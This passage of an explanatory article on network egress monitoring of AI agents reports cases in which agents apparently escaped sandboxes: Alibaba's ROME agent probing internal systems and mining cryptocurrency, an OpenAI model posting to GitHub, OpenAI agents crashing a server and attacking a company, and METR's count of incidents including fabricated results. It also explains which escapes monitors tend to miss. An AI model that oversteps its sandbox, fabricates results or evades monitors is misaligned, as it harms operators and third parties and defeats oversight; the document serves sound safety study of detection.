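Frequent false alarms could still undermine the rule. A responder who has cleared 50 alarms in a row, and whose colleagues complain about every pause, has a strong incentive to find an innocent explanation before the half hour is over. The company can check for this by planting true alarms and counting how many lead to a pause.

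### When a firewall gave the first sign

Network monitoring can provide the first evidence that an agent has reached outside its sandbox. An Alibaba team reported such a case from the training of ROME, an agent that carries out tasks by running commands. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, though nobody had asked the agent for either.

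The firewall showed which servers the traffic came from, but not why they were sending it. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. The violations recurred over several training runs, and the team found the cause by matching the firewall's alert times with records of the agent's actions.

The firewall probably succeeded here because nobody should be mining cryptocurrency on a training server, and mining traffic is fairly recognisable. A rule against mining is the kind of narrow rule that worked best on live networks. OpenAI's agents sent their requests through a package server that was supposed to contact outside sites, so a rule about which machines may use the internet would not have caught them. The Alibaba team doesn't report how many false alarms the firewall usually raised, so this incident isn't evidence that its alerts were precise.

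OpenAI disclosed another case in July 2026, separate from the Hugging Face attack, in which a model reached outside its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-hosting site. Traffic volume and destination would be poor clues in a case like this, because a post can be a few kilobytes of text and many coding agents need GitHub for their work. Detecting such a post would require information about which account the agent used and whether anyone had asked it to post.

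### Cases that came to light

These incidents establish that agents can get past a real sandbox without anyone directing them to, and that competent staff can see a true alarm and still not stop the agent. One well-documented case is enough to show that these things can happen. But the detection rate of egress monitoring can't be calculated from such cases, however many there are, because they don't include the attempts that nobody noticed.

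Undiscovered incidents probably differ from the known ones. OpenAI's agents crashed a server and attacked a company that had its own security team. ROME's traffic matched a pattern that firewalls look for. An agent that sent one password to an approved website would have done none of these things. Suppose half of all incidents are easy to notice and half are hard to notice, and organisations discover 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second. Nine out of ten known incidents would then be easy to notice, so a monitor designed around them would mostly be designed for the easier half.

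A larger collection of incidents helps only if it records how each one was discovered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving the agents of large AI companies, including escapes from test environments, fabricated results and actions that users did not want. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside experts lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. For egress monitoring, the most useful records would be the alarms that staff saw and dismissed before each incident, and the number of similar alarms that turned out to be harmless.
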